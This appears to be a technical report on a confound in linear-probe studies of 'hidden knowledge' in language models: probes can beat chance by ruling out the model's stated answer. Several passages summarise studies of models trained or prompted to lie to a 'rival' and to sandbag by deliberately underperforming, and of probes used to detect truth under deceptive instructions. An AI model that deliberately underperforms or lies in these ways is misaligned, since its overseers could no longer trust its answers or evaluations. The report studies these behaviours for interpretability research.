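# Elimination strategies as a confound in linear probe readouts of model knowledge

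## What does a linear probe show about what a model knows?

A linear probe is a small classifier trained to predict a label from a neural network's internal activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output. In work on language models, the label is often the correct answer to a question. A probe sometimes predicts the correct answer to a question that the model has just answered wrongly. Many researchers take this as evidence of hidden knowledge, meaning information about the correct answer that is present in the activations but not shown in the model's answer. Whether it is good evidence depends on what else the probe could have learned from the activations.

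### From a question to an answer letter

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for every token that could come next. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti et al., 2024) describes how the transformer, the standard design, does this. The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and passes it through a stack of layers that each add to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) calls the running total of the embedding and all earlier layers' outputs the residual stream. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. A layer's output stays in the stream until a later layer deletes it, so the stream can carry a lot of information that is irrelevant to the next token.

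After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix (the "unembedding") to get one raw score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

Suppose a prompt asks which planet has the shortest day, lists the options (A) Mars, (B) Earth, (C) Jupiter and (D) Mercury, and ends where the letter should go. If the model's logits for the four letters are 11.2, 14.0, 13.1 and 9.8, softmax over those four gives B about 67% and C about 27%. If the model always outputs its top-scoring token, it answers B. B is the asserted option, meaning the answer the model gives or is about to give, whether or not it is correct. The correct answer here is C, since Jupiter turns once in roughly ten hours.

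### Training and scoring a probe

To probe the model, a researcher picks a layer and a token position and records the residual stream vector h found there. For a question with k options, the probe holds a weight vector w_j and a constant b_j for each option j, and computes

score_j = w_j · h + b_j

The option with the highest score is the probe's answer. A linear probe does nothing else, and this simplicity is deliberate. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) reports the worry that a more complex probe might infer features that the network itself does not use.

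Training the probe does not change the language model. The researcher runs the model on many questions with known answers, saves h each time, and fits the probe's weights, usually by logistic regression, so that the correct option tends to score highest. The researcher then tests the probe on questions held out from the fitting. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained probes on 90% of a set of 2,365 four-option school science questions and tested on the rest. When their probe scored options one at a time, they kept all four options of a question together in either the training set or the test set, because options from one question are correlated.

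Accuracy is the share of test questions on which the probe's top option is correct. Guessing among k equally likely options gives an accuracy of 1/k, or 25% for four options. Accuracy is misleading when a probe instead labels each option as correct or incorrect. Three in four options are incorrect, so a probe that rejects every option is right 75% of the time without having learned anything. Wong and colleagues therefore also report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect, and anything below 0.5 means that positive cases tend to score lower than negative ones.

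### Decodable, computed, used

The inference at issue is that the model knew the correct answer if a linear probe predicts that answer well above chance on wrong-answer trials, the questions on which the asserted option is incorrect.

In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) used prompts that assign one value to a first variable and another to a second, with filler text after each, and then ask for the first variable's value. When the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B named a wrong value, a linear probe on its last layer recovered the right one 74% of the time. They put chance at about 2%, treating the roughly fifty candidate values as equally likely. They interpret this result to mean that the model had encoded the answer but failed to use it. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) makes this inference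 by definition, counting the model as possessing the corresponding "knowledge-signal" whenever the probe identifies the correct answer.

This runs together three claims that can come apart:

- The answer is *decodable*: some linear function of the activations names it more often than chance.
- The model has *computed* it: part of the network worked the answer out, so the activations contain the answer itself and not merely ingredients from which a probe can assemble a good guess.
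- The model *uses* it: the output depends on it.

Probe accuracy is direct evidence for the first claim only.

A probe trained on correct answers will use anything that correlates with them, so being able to decode an answer doesn't show that the model computed it. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a 0.6-billion-parameter model a list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. A probe on the activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96. They then deleted the premises, which makes the logical question unanswerable, and a probe still reached 0.82. Much of the signal evidently came from the candidate sentence alone (a negated sentence, for instance, often sounds less plausible). This shortcut mostly disappeared only on items where the false conclusion was a grammatical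 sentence using the same words in different roles. On those items, the probe scored 0.92 with the premises and 0.59 without them, a gap that is better evidence of computation than the 0.96 alone.

Belinkov objects that researchers train the probe and the model separately, and that nothing in the procedure connects the two. The probe's success shows that activations correlate with a label, but testing whether the model uses the information requires changing the activations and observing the output. Belinkov's review reports mixed results from such tests. One group shifted a model's activations in the direction indicated by a probe for grammatical number, and the model got better at sentences that test subject-verb agreement. Another group, led by Elazar, repeatedly removed the directions from which linear probes could read a property such as part of speech, and found that removing an easily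 decoded property did not always cause a large loss in the model's performance.

Later work has made the second result more precise. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer models on strings of nested brackets, where the relevant variables are known exactly. Nesting depth, distance in the parse tree and the identity of the bracket due to close next were all decodable. Deleting the residual stream directions for depth or distance had almost no effect. Blocking the model's attention from a closing bracket to its matching opener cut accuracy on far-apart pairs by about 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random connection. Other interventions indicated that depth and distance do influence where the model directs its attention, so "decodable but unused" is slightly too strong. *Causality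 ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the reverse mismatch in vision models that count objects. Swapping certain activations between inputs changes the prediction, although probes recover little about the count from them.

Something similar happens with answer letters. Wong and colleagues found that the position of the winning option becomes decodable right after the model has read the last option, well before it has to produce a letter. Transplanting that part of the activations from one run into another at this point had a negligible effect on the output, but doing so at the final token before the letter had a large effect. By late 2026, the caution that decodable information may not affect the output was common in the literature, and *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) repeats it as background.

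To have hidden knowledge on a question it gets wrong, a model must have computed the correct answer and then lost or overridden it. Nobody claims that the model used the correct answer to choose its letter, since it chose a different one. The usual test of whether a model uses information is to remove that information and see whether behaviour changes. This test is not much help here, because a model that doesn't use the correct answer would behave the same without it.

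### Knowledge as ranking

The most careful attempt to pin the idea down is probably that of Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*. They define knowledge relative to a scoring method, meaning any function that uses the model to give a question and a candidate answer a number. For a given question, take every pair consisting of one correct and one plausible but incorrect answer. The degree of knowledge is

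K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all such pairs)

and the model knows the answer perfectly, by that scoring method, when K = 1. External methods may use only the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens. Internal methods may use the activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal method gives a higher average K than every external one, by a margin too large to be noise.

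K resembles the AUROC, but it compares only answers to the same question, whereas researchers usually compute the AUROC over a whole dataset. If some questions have mostly correct candidates and others mostly wrong ones, a probe can get a high AUROC by recognising the easy questions, but this doesn't raise K.

In one of their examples, Gemma 2 9B was asked which company produces the Volvo B58 (a bus, though BMW makes an engine called the B58). The model generated five distinct answers, and the researchers added the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", which it had not produced in 1,000 samples. Two of the six answers were correct ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four were wrong, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Ranking the answers by the model's probability of generating them put the correct answer first in three pairs, so K = 0.375. Ranking them by the probability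 that the model would say "yes" when asked if the answer was correct got five pairs right, and ranking them by the probe's score got all eight. The probe's highest score was only 0.465, however, so as a yes-or-no classifier with the usual cut-off it would have rejected both correct answers. "Perfect knowledge" here means only that the correct answers score higher than the wrong ones, even if all the scores are low.

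In the full study, Gekhman and colleagues asked three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters roughly 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, had another model grade them, and added the reference answer if it had not come up. The probe beat the best external method in all twelve combinations of model and question type, with an average relative gap of 40%. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama, and Gekhman and colleagues do not explain the difference. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never generated it in 1,000 samples. The figure was 7.2% under a stricter count, which also required that no correct answer in any wording had appeared and that the model gave the reference answer a probability below 1%.

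Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on questions the model got right, with the model's top answer as the positive example and a wrong answer from more random sampling as the negative. The 9% is hard to dismiss because a probe that had merely learned "likely answers are correct" would rank a never-sampled answer near the bottom. The probe may still have relied on a subtler cue, since the positive examples all matched the dataset's wording exactly, as the added reference answers do. But that cue would also have to place the reference answer above every well-formed wrong answer on the list. The practical gain was modest, with 23.7% accuracy when picking among the sampled answers by probe score, against 22.3% when picking by output probability.

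The definition also requires beating *every* external method, and the study tried only three. In the logic task of Villuri and colleagues, most of the information that looked hidden was available in the output scores. Their small model answered YES to all 1,200 items, half of which were false, so its answers carried no information. But the difference between its YES and NO logits separated true items from false ones with an AUROC of 0.89, without a probe or any training. Moving the cut-off between YES and NO raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

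Gekhman and colleagues caution, about probes that judge single statements, that a model can know an answer is wrong without knowing which answer is right. This gap is much narrower when a question has four lettered options than when the answer could be any of hundreds of authors.

### A model that answers B

In the planets example, the model answered B, Earth. A researcher takes the residual stream vector from just before the answer letter and applies a four-way probe, which returns 0.6 for A, −1.7 for B, 1.1 for C and 0.4 for D. The highest score is for C, which is the correct answer.

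Perhaps some layer computed that Jupiter spins fastest, and a later one failed to pass this on. That would be hidden knowledge in the full sense. But C was also the runner-up in the model's own logits, with 27% of the probability, so the probe may have found only this ranking, which the output scores already reveal. Or it may have found only that the model was about to answer B. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* also trained probes to name the option that the model itself chooses, and their accuracy often exceeded 90%, so the vector very likely encoded this answer. A probe that had learned to score B lower on questions like this one could then have ruled it out and landed on Jupiter by luck. The scores are compatible with all three explanations, so they don't show which information the probe used.

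## How can a probe find the right answer by ruling out the stated one?

A probe that rules out Earth and then picks Jupiter at random is right by luck. Over many four-option questions that the model answers incorrectly, this strategy finds the right answer one time in three, above the usual 25% chance rate. So a probe can beat chance on these questions even if it reads only the model's stated option from the activations.

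### The elimination baseline

Let T be the correct option, A the asserted option (the variable, not the letter of the first option) and k the number of options. Assume that T is equally likely to be any of the k options, and that a model which answers wrongly is equally likely to assert any of the k − 1 incorrect ones. On wrong-answer trials, every pairing of a correct option t with a different asserted option a then has the same probability:

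P(T = t, A = a) = 1/k × 1/(k − 1)

Fixing A leaves k − 1 equally likely candidates for T, so

P(T = t | A = a) = 1/(k − 1)

If the model wrongly asserts Earth, then Mars, Jupiter and Mercury each have a one-in-three chance of being correct. This is the elimination baseline, the accuracy a probe can reach on wrong-answer trials just by ruling out the asserted option. Under these assumptions, no rule that uses only the asserted option can do better, and any rule that never picks that option does equally well. For example, a rule that picks Earth when the model asserted Mars, and Mars otherwise, scores 1/3.

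The derivation is original to this report, but psychologists have long applied the same baseline to people. *Contrast discrimination* (Solomon, 2007) traces the method to a 1961 experiment by Swets, Tanner and Birdsall, in which observers chose which of four moments was most likely to have contained a faint flash, and then which was second most likely. If errors are unlucky guesses, the second choice after a wrong first one should be right a third of the time, but the observers were right more often than that.

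Perez, Donoso and Medina (2010), in *A critical experimental study of the classical tactile threshold theory*, ran a three-option version with a weak vibration on the fingertip. After a wrong first choice, their five subjects picked the right interval 150 times out of 223, or 67%. The study compared this with a chance rate of one half, which is 1/(k − 1) for three options. If it had used one third, even a subject who felt nothing would have looked sensitive, because guessing would give about 111 correct second choices, more than five standard errors above the expected 74.

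The same mistake is easy to make with probes. If a model has answered 1,000 four-option questions wrongly, a probe that guesses blindly gets about 250 right, with a standard error of √(1000 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 13.7. A probe that only rules out the asserted option and guesses among the other three gets about 333 right, which is six standard errors higher. Blind guessing would do this well roughly three times in a billion, so any ordinary significance test against 25% would reject chance. But the test rejects only the hypothesis that the activations carry no information about T, and information about which option the model asserted is enough to make that hypothesis false. Even with 110 questions, an eliminating probe would score two standard errors above 25% on average.

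A score at the baseline doesn't show that the knowledge is absent, either. Solomon was one of the three observers in his own study, and for the faintest stimuli his second choices fitted the unlucky-guess theory. He notes that he may have ignored what he saw and picked them more or less at random.

### How a linear probe does it

Elimination sounds like a reasoning step, but a linear probe needs only negative weights to do it.

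The model's choice is easy to read from its activations because the model computes that choice almost linearly. Villuri and colleagues explain this for yes-or-no questions. If the output must be one of two tokens, the answer depends only on the sign of u · h, where h is the final state and u is the difference between the two tokens' rows in the unembedding matrix. With k answer letters, the choice depends on which of the k logits is highest.

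Suppose that for each option j there is a direction d_j such that d_j · h is 1 if the model asserts j and 0 if it doesn't. Give the probe the weights

w_j = −c × d_j

for some positive number c, and set all the constants b_j to zero. The asserted option then scores −c and every other option scores 0. Small differences between the constants, or noise elsewhere in the activations, break the tie among the rest.

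Ordinary training produces these weights. Logistic regression penalises a probe by the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the correct option. With c = 0, a four-way probe gives each option 25% and has an average penalty of ln 4 ≈ 1.39. With c = 3, it gives the asserted option 1.6% and spreads the rest evenly, and as c grows the penalty falls towards ln 3 ≈ 1.10. If the model got every training question wrong, ruling out the asserted option always lowers the penalty, and the probe will learn to do so as far as the activations allow.

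The reading of A needn't be perfect. Say the probe identifies the asserted option on a share r of trials and otherwise rules out one of the other options at random. It then scores

r/(k − 1) + (1 − r)(k − 2)/(k − 1)²

For k = 4 and r = 0.9, the formula gives 32.2%. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, r was often above 0.9, so probes on that paper's activations could get nearly the full benefit of elimination. At r = 1/4, where the probe is only guessing what the model said, the formula gives 25%.

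### Eliminating against following

On most questions that researchers give to capable models, elimination would be a terrible strategy. Let q be the share of trials on which the model is right, and keep the assumption that its errors are uniform. A probe that follows the model, naming A itself as the correct answer, scores q. A probe that eliminates can only be right when the model is wrong, so it scores (1 − q)/(k − 1). Eliminating wins when

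(1 − q)/(k − 1) > q, which simplifies to q < 1/k

Ruling out the model's stated answer and guessing at random among the rest scores higher than following that answer only when the model does worse than blind guessing. With four options and a model that is right 70% of the time, following scores 70% and eliminating scores 10%. If the model is right 10% of the time, following scores 10% and eliminating scores 30%.

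The value of q in the probe's *training* data determines the sign of its weights. A probe that reads only A and learns from a mostly correct model will learn to follow A, so it will score exactly zero on wrong-answer trials.

Jayabahu (2026) produced nearly this result in *The Truth Was Never Gone*. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it lied on every rival trial in the evaluation, then fitted a probe for the true bit on ally trials only. The truth and the prescribed answer are the same on ally trials, so a probe that fits the training labels could be tracking either one. On rival trials, where the two are opposites, the probe's AUROC for the truth was 0.006 at the final layer, an almost perfectly reversed ranking.

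A reader who took the probe for a truth detector might conclude that the model had erased the truth. But reversing the score gives an AUROC of 0.994, which with two options is elimination at its most powerful. Nothing about the labels forces this outcome, though. In two other cases, the trained models gave rivals one constant answer whatever the bit was, and probes fitted on ally trials still ranked the truth mostly the right way round, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. (Fitting on honest and lying trials together is a separate matter, since no single sign for the asserted option suits both.)

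A probe trained on correctness labels can instead track whether the model endorses an answer, which is a subtler form of following than copying a letter. Correctness and endorsement are hard to separate because they usually agree. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) sampled answers from four models of up to 14 billion parameters, asked each model whether its answer was correct, and compared wrong answers that the model endorsed with correct answers that it rejected. A direction fitted only on correctness labels gave the wrong-but-endorsed answers higher scores in all eight tests of transfer between mathematics and film trivia. Lu selected these cases for confident disagreement, so they don't show how often such errors occur in ordinary use.

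For ordinary mistakes, the risk of elimination depends on which trials the researcher uses to fit the probe. If the model is usually right, fitting on all trials pushes the probe to follow the stated answer, so elimination is a poor explanation if the probe still does well on the errors. The risk is greatest when someone has trained or instructed the model to lie, which makes q close to zero by design, or when the researcher fits the probe only on wrong-answer trials, which sets q to zero however good the model is.

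A model that knows nothing and guesses on 1,000 four-option questions will get about 250 right. Suppose a researcher looking for hidden knowledge discards those 250, trains an eliminating probe on some of the other 750, and finds that the probe is right on a third of the remaining questions. Applied to all 1,000 questions, the same probe would get 0 out of 250 right where the model guessed correctly and 250 out of 750 right where it guessed wrong, or 25% overall. The probe's accuracy was a third instead of 25% because the researcher used the answer key to choose the questions.

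### Errors with a pattern

The figure 1/(k − 1) assumes uniform errors. If a lying model instead always asserts the letter after the correct one, going back to the first letter after the last, the asserted option completely determines the correct one. For example, if it asserts C, the answer is B. A linear probe can exploit this by giving each option a positive weight on the direction for the next letter, and it would score 100% using only the asserted option.

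The fair baseline is therefore the best possible prediction of T from A, whatever form the errors take:

best accuracy from A = the sum, over each asserted option a, of the largest P(T = t, A = a)

The table gives this value for some four-option cases in which each option is correct equally often. The last column gives the mutual information I(T;A), the average number of bits by which learning A reduces uncertainty about T.

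| Model's behaviour | Best accuracy from A | I(T;A), of 2 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Right on 70% of trials, uniform errors | 70%, by following | 0.64 |
| Right on 25%, uniform errors | 25% | 0 |
| Never right, uniform errors | 33%, by eliminating | 0.42 |
| Never right, next letter 60% of the time, the other two 20% each | 60% | 0.63 |
| Never right, always the next letter | 100% | 2 |

The fourth row is the main practical concern. A researcher who knows about elimination and compares a probe's 55% accuracy with a 33% baseline would report 22 percentage points of hidden knowledge, even though a probe could reach 60% using the asserted letter alone.

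Systematic errors are common in other fields that decode choices. Some brain-computer interfaces let paralysed people type by watching a grid of characters while a computer identifies the intended one from their brain activity. *Evaluating True BCI Communication Rate through Mutual Information and Language Models* (Speier, Arnold and Pouratian, 2013) uses earlier measurements from one such design, in which about 41% of wrong selections were next to the intended character, another 45% were elsewhere in its row or column, and only 15% were farther away. A wrong selection therefore narrows down the intended character considerably, and Speier and colleagues accounted for this in their measure of how much information the system transmits.

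A strong preference for certain letters is mostly a different problem from elimination, though the two look similar. In *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026), Cacioli told three small models to underperform deliberately on ten-option questions, and one of them, Llama-3-8B, concentrated its answers on E and F. In a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Cacioli rotated the options so that each letter had different content. The model chose E on 51% of questions before the rotation and 50% after.

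If such a habit is independent of where the correct answer is, it leaves the elimination baseline unchanged. When the model answers E and is wrong, the other nine letters are equally likely to be correct, and the best accuracy from A is still 1/9. But the habit changes how often each letter is correct on wrong-answer trials. After the rotation, Llama-3-8B was right 72% of the time when the correct answer was at E and 4% of the time when it was in first position. If the positions were about equally common and overall accuracy stayed near the 22% of the unrotated version, the correct answer was at E on fewer than 4% of the wrong-answer trials and in first position on about 12%. A probe that ignored the activations and always named the first letter would then score 12% on a test where chance is supposedly 10%.

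To estimate the fair baseline, the researcher uses the training questions to count how often each option is correct for each asserted option, then predicts the most common one on held-out questions and scores those predictions. This is the simplest output-only baseline, meaning the accuracy of a classifier that sees only the model's output. Scoring on the training questions would inflate the accuracy, because the largest count is partly due to chance. With 1,000 wrong-answer trials and uniform errors, it would give about 36% instead of 33%. Because this baseline uses only option letters, it can miss patterns in the content, such as a model that lies about numbers by always choosing the next larger one.

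### Elimination in bits

Accuracy mixes together what the probe got from A and what it got from the rest of the activations. Information theory separates them. Write H for the activations. If H determines A, then

I(T;H) = I(T;A) + I(T;H|A)

The first term on the right is the information the asserted option gives about the correct one, and the second is the information the activations add once the asserted option is known. The equation follows from the chain rule for mutual information, which splits the information H and A together give about T into these two terms. Since H determines A, adding A to H provides no further information, so the total is I(T;H).

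At the last layer and the final token, H determines A if the model always outputs its top-scoring option, for the reason Villuri and colleagues give. They also note that each step from final state to score difference to answer can lose information about the truth but not add any. At an earlier layer, or when the model samples its letter from the probabilities, H does not fully determine A. The left-hand side then needs an extra term, I(T;A|H), for the information about the truth that the answer provides beyond the activations.

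Uniform lies make the first term easy to compute. Uncertainty about T is log2(k) bits before learning A and log2(k − 1) bits afterwards, so

I(T;A) = log2(k) − log2(k − 1) = log2(k/(k − 1))

If a model always answers wrongly, ruling out its stated answer provides 0.415 of the 2 bits needed to identify the correct answer, T, among four options. With two options, it provides the full 1 bit, so no probe result on those trials can show that the activations hold more information about T than the stated answer does. The problem shrinks as options are added because ruling out one of them reveals less about T.

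For a model that is right on a share q of trials, with uniform errors, the general form is

I(T;A) = log2(k) + q log2(q) + (1 − q) log2((1 − q)/(k − 1))

The formula gives zero only at q = 1/k, where following the stated answer and eliminating it score equally. Engineers of brain-computer interfaces use it as a standard performance measure, and *Performance assessment in brain-computer interface-based augmentative and alternative communication* warns that breaking its assumption of uniform errors can produce unexpected results. *Effect of Distracting Background Speech in an Auditory Brain–Computer Interface* uses the four-option version but sets the result to zero whenever accuracy is below 25%, because the formula would otherwise award bits for "erroneous information". This makes sense for a typing device, whose user gains nothing from reliably wrong letters. But a probe can eliminate reliably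 wrong answers, which uses the same information that this rule discards.

Any hidden knowledge would have to be in the second term, I(T;H|A), but a positive value isn't enough to establish it. The term also includes whatever can be learned from the model's scores for the other options, such as that Jupiter is the runner-up. Without limits on how information is extracted, the term is also nearly meaningless for this purpose. If the activations identify the question, and the question has one correct answer, then H determines T in principle, even if the model has no knowledge of Jupiter. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) makes the general point that any reversible re-encoding of a text has the same mutual information with a label as the text itself. It therefore counts only the information that a limited family of functions, such as linear probes, can extract.

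Hewitt and colleagues' method trains one probe on a baseline together with the activations and another on the baseline together with zeros, and takes the difference in performance. Here the baseline would be A, the asserted option. This can give a different result from comparing separate probes on the activations and on A. Suppose that a middle layer doesn't yet encode the asserted option but holds a faint trace of the correct one, so that a probe on it scores 30% on four-option wrong-answer trials. A simple comparison would find nothing, because 30% is below the elimination baseline of 33%. But the probe couldn't have used elimination, since the layer doesn't encode the asserted option. If the trace's errors are uniform and unrelated to the model's choice, a probe with access to both the layer and A would score about 38% by following the trace unless it points to the asserted option. In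 Hewitt and colleagues' own tests on ELMo, an early language model, switching from separate probes to this method raised the estimate of part-of-speech information in the top layer from 0.16 to 0.20 bits.

### When the model does the eliminating

"Elimination" can also describe something quite different, namely the model itself steering clear of the correct option in order to lie. When the *probe* eliminates, neither the probe nor the model needs to know anything about the subject, as the example of the guessing model shows. When the *model* eliminates, it needs some access to which options are right or wrong. (In a third sense, the term refers to a way of reasoning towards the right answer. Balepur, Palta and Rudinger (2023), in *It's Not Easy Being Wrong*, asked models of that time to name the incorrect one of two options, and they always did worse than when naming the correct one.)

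The argument that avoidance requires knowledge comes from clinical tests for faked impairment, and Cacioli applied it to language models. A person who can't answer a multiple-choice test scores at chance, so someone who scores well below chance must be using information about the answers. If a model guessed blindly on 1,000 four-option questions, the probability of getting them all wrong would be one in 10^125. We could therefore conclude from such a result alone that the model had information about the answers, unless the prompt dictated the wrong letters.

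Telling a model to do badly doesn't guarantee that it will avoid the right answer. Under the instruction to underperform, accuracy was at least 15.6% in all twelve of Cacioli's combinations of model and subject, where chance is 10%. Two of the models largely ignored the instruction, while Llama-3-8B chose the answer letters it tends to pick. Telling the models to pick the option least likely to be correct worked much better on the two that had ignored the first instruction. Qwen-2.5-7B then scored 2.4% on economics, or about 4 correct answers out of 167, where guessing would give about 17. Llama-3-8B stayed above 10% even with this prompt.

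Cacioli's conclusion that the models are capable of "answer-aware avoidance" may be slightly too generous. As Gekhman and colleagues cautioned, knowing a wrong answer doesn't require knowing the right one, and a model can lie if it knows that just one option is wrong. Suppose a model is sure that Mars doesn't have the shortest day, because a day there is about as long as on Earth, but doesn't know which of the other three planets does. It can lie by saying Mars. Its accuracy on such questions would be zero, far below chance. A probe that read only the asserted option would score 33% by ruling it out and guessing among the other three, even if nothing in the activations favoured Jupiter, the right answer, over Mercury.

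## What does masking the asserted option reveal?

If a probe might be succeeding by ruling out Earth, the obvious remedy is to mask Earth. A researcher could drop Earth from the probe's choices at scoring, delete it from the prompt and rerun the model, read the activations before the model states its answer, or project the model's choice out of the activations and retrain the probe. These are all masking in some sense, but they test different things.

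The table gives the accuracy to expect on four-option wrong-answer trials from probes that guess blindly, eliminate the asserted option or follow it.

| Procedure | Guessing | Eliminating | Following |
|---|---|---|---|
| No masking | 25% | 33% | 0% |
| Asserted option dropped at scoring | 33% | 33% | accuracy of its second choice |
| Asserted option deleted from the prompt, model wrong again | 33% | 50% | 0% |
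| Activations read early, choice already decodable | 25% | 33% | 0% |
| Asserted option projected out, probe retrained | 25% | 25% | 25% |

These figures are predictions that assume uniform errors. No published study seems to have both masked the asserted option for a knowledge probe and varied the number of options, though several experiments test parts of this account.

### Dropping the option at scoring

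This form of masking takes the least work because the prompt, the activations and the probe all stay the same. The researcher discards the asserted option's score and takes the highest of the others. Earth had the lowest score in the planets example, so the probe still picks Jupiter without it. The procedure makes sense only on wrong-answer trials, since on the others it would discard the correct option, so the researcher needs the answer key to tell them apart.

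Discarding an option that is never correct can't lower accuracy. Let a be the probe's accuracy before masking, f the share of trials on which it named the asserted option, and s the accuracy of its second choice on those trials. Then

masked accuracy = a + f × s

Masking the asserted option raises a guessing probe's accuracy from 25% to 33%, because the probe picks that option on a quarter of trials and its second choice is right on a third of those. An eliminating probe never picks the asserted option, so its accuracy stays at 33%. A following probe always picks it, so its accuracy goes from zero to that of its second choice.

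A probe that had learned only the model's own ranking of the four letters could also jump from 0% before masking to 45% after. With the asserted option masked, it would choose the model's runner-up, which may well be right more often than chance. The jump alone therefore doesn't show that the asserted option had been hiding a truth signal.

Masking at scoring puts probes on a common scale but leaves the confound in place. After masking, 33% is chance accuracy however the probe reaches it, so only accuracy above 33% counts. With 1,000 trials the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, so chance could easily explain 35% but would be unlikely to explain 40%.

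Masking also leaves the asserted option encoded in the activations, so the scores of the other options can still depend on it. A probe that exploits a pattern in the model's errors therefore works just as well after masking, and the fair baseline is still the best prediction of the correct option from the asserted one. With only two options, masking a wrong answer leaves only the correct one, so the probe's choice reveals nothing.

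With uniform errors, masking does remove the confound from a ranking measure such as the K of Gekhman and colleagues, which is how often a correct answer outscores a wrong one. An eliminating probe always ranks the correct answer above the asserted option, and ranks it above each of the other two wrong options half the time, so it scores 67%. Without the asserted option it scores 50%, the same as guessing. A following probe goes from 33% to 50%. A researcher who has the option scores can compute both measures from them.

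### Deleting the option from the prompt

Removing the asserted option and running the model again changes the model's answer. If the first answer was Earth, the new one might be Mars. A probe that reads the new answer can rule out Mars, and Earth is no longer on the list, which leaves Jupiter and Mercury. In general, k − 1 options remain in the prompt and the new wrong answer removes one more, so the elimination baseline becomes 1/(k − 2), or 50% for four options. A researcher who kept the old baseline of 33% would wrongly attribute 17 percentage points of an eliminating probe's accuracy to hidden knowledge.

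The new baseline applies only to questions that the model gets wrong both times. A model that guesses will get a third of the reduced questions right, and the baseline excludes those.

If a model lies consistently, a researcher can find the correct answer without a probe by deleting each option the model chooses. It might choose Earth, then Mars, then Mercury, which leaves only Jupiter, the correct answer. A model guessing at random would leave the correct answer until last on a quarter of four-option questions (3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2), so a rate well above that shows that the model has information about the answers, for the same reason that accuracy far below chance does.

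The model's second answer isn't always its second choice. Cacioli found that Llama-3-8B has a preference for E, for example. If a researcher deletes option E and re-letters the rest, the old F becomes the new E, and a model with a similar preference may well assert it for that reason.

Masking an option is also different from deleting it. In *Option-ID Based Elimination For Multiple Choice Questions*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to improve models' answers by discarding the options that the models rated least likely. They compared replacing an option's text with the placeholder MASK, which keeps its letter in the list, with deleting the option and re-lettering the rest. They tested Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-14B on seven-option arithmetic questions and ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style benchmark, using two different rules for what to discard. Deleting scored higher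 than masking in all eight comparisons, by 3.6 to 9.6 percentage points. In seven of the eight, masking scored lower than leaving every option in.

Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the probability models still give to the letters of blanked options. That is plausible, but they don't report how much probability those letters received. They also blanked the options the model ranked lowest, whereas masking the asserted option blanks the one it ranked highest. If the model chose that option partly because of a bias toward its letter, the letter would probably receive more probability when blanked than the letters in their experiment did.

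For a probe, such leftovers blur the baseline. Suppose the model asserts the blanked letter on a share m of the repeated trials. Its answer then rules out nothing new, and the elimination baseline becomes

m/(k − 1) + (1 − m)/(k − 2)

With four options and m = 20%, this is 47% instead of 50%. Deletion avoids the problem.

Deletion creates another problem if the researcher reuses a probe trained on the full prompts. If Earth is deleted but the letters A, C and D stay, Jupiter is still C but is now second in the list. Whether this makes a probe less accurate depends on where it reads the activations, as Wong and colleagues found when they applied their trained probes, unchanged, to prompts with the option letters shuffled and the option texts left in place. Right after the last option, the probes could still predict the winning option's position from the middle layers, but not its new letter.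 Just before the answer, they could predict the letter from the late layers, but their accuracy for position collapsed. This suggests that the two models tested, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B, first pick an option by its content and only later bind it to a letter. The safest course is to retrain the probe on prompts with the option already deleted.

### Reading before the answer

Activations often encode a model's answer well before the model writes it. When they do, applying the probe early prevents it from copying the written answer but does little to hide the coming answer from it.

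*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) used linear probes at the last token of the prompt to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B would output "True" or "False". The probes predicted the answers with high accuracy under truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions, peaking around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. The paper takes this as a sign that the model's factual signal survives, but predicting what a model will say requires only information about the coming answer.

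Probing earlier, at the end of the option list, may not help either, since Wong and colleagues could already decode the winning option there. They sometimes describe the target of their probes as the correct option and sometimes as the option the model outputs. These are probably the same for most easy science questions, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the correct answer or only the model's choice is decodable at that point.

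Even the activations right after each option help determine the answer. Wong and colleagues ran pairs of prompts that differed in which letter the correct option had. For each option, they then copied a single number, the activation's position along the probe's direction, from one run into the other. In Llama, this restored 87% of the difference in the original answer's logit when they matched the options by letter, and essentially none when they matched them by content. Qwen showed the same pattern, with 45% restored. So a probe that reads these activations may be reading something the model uses to choose its answer.

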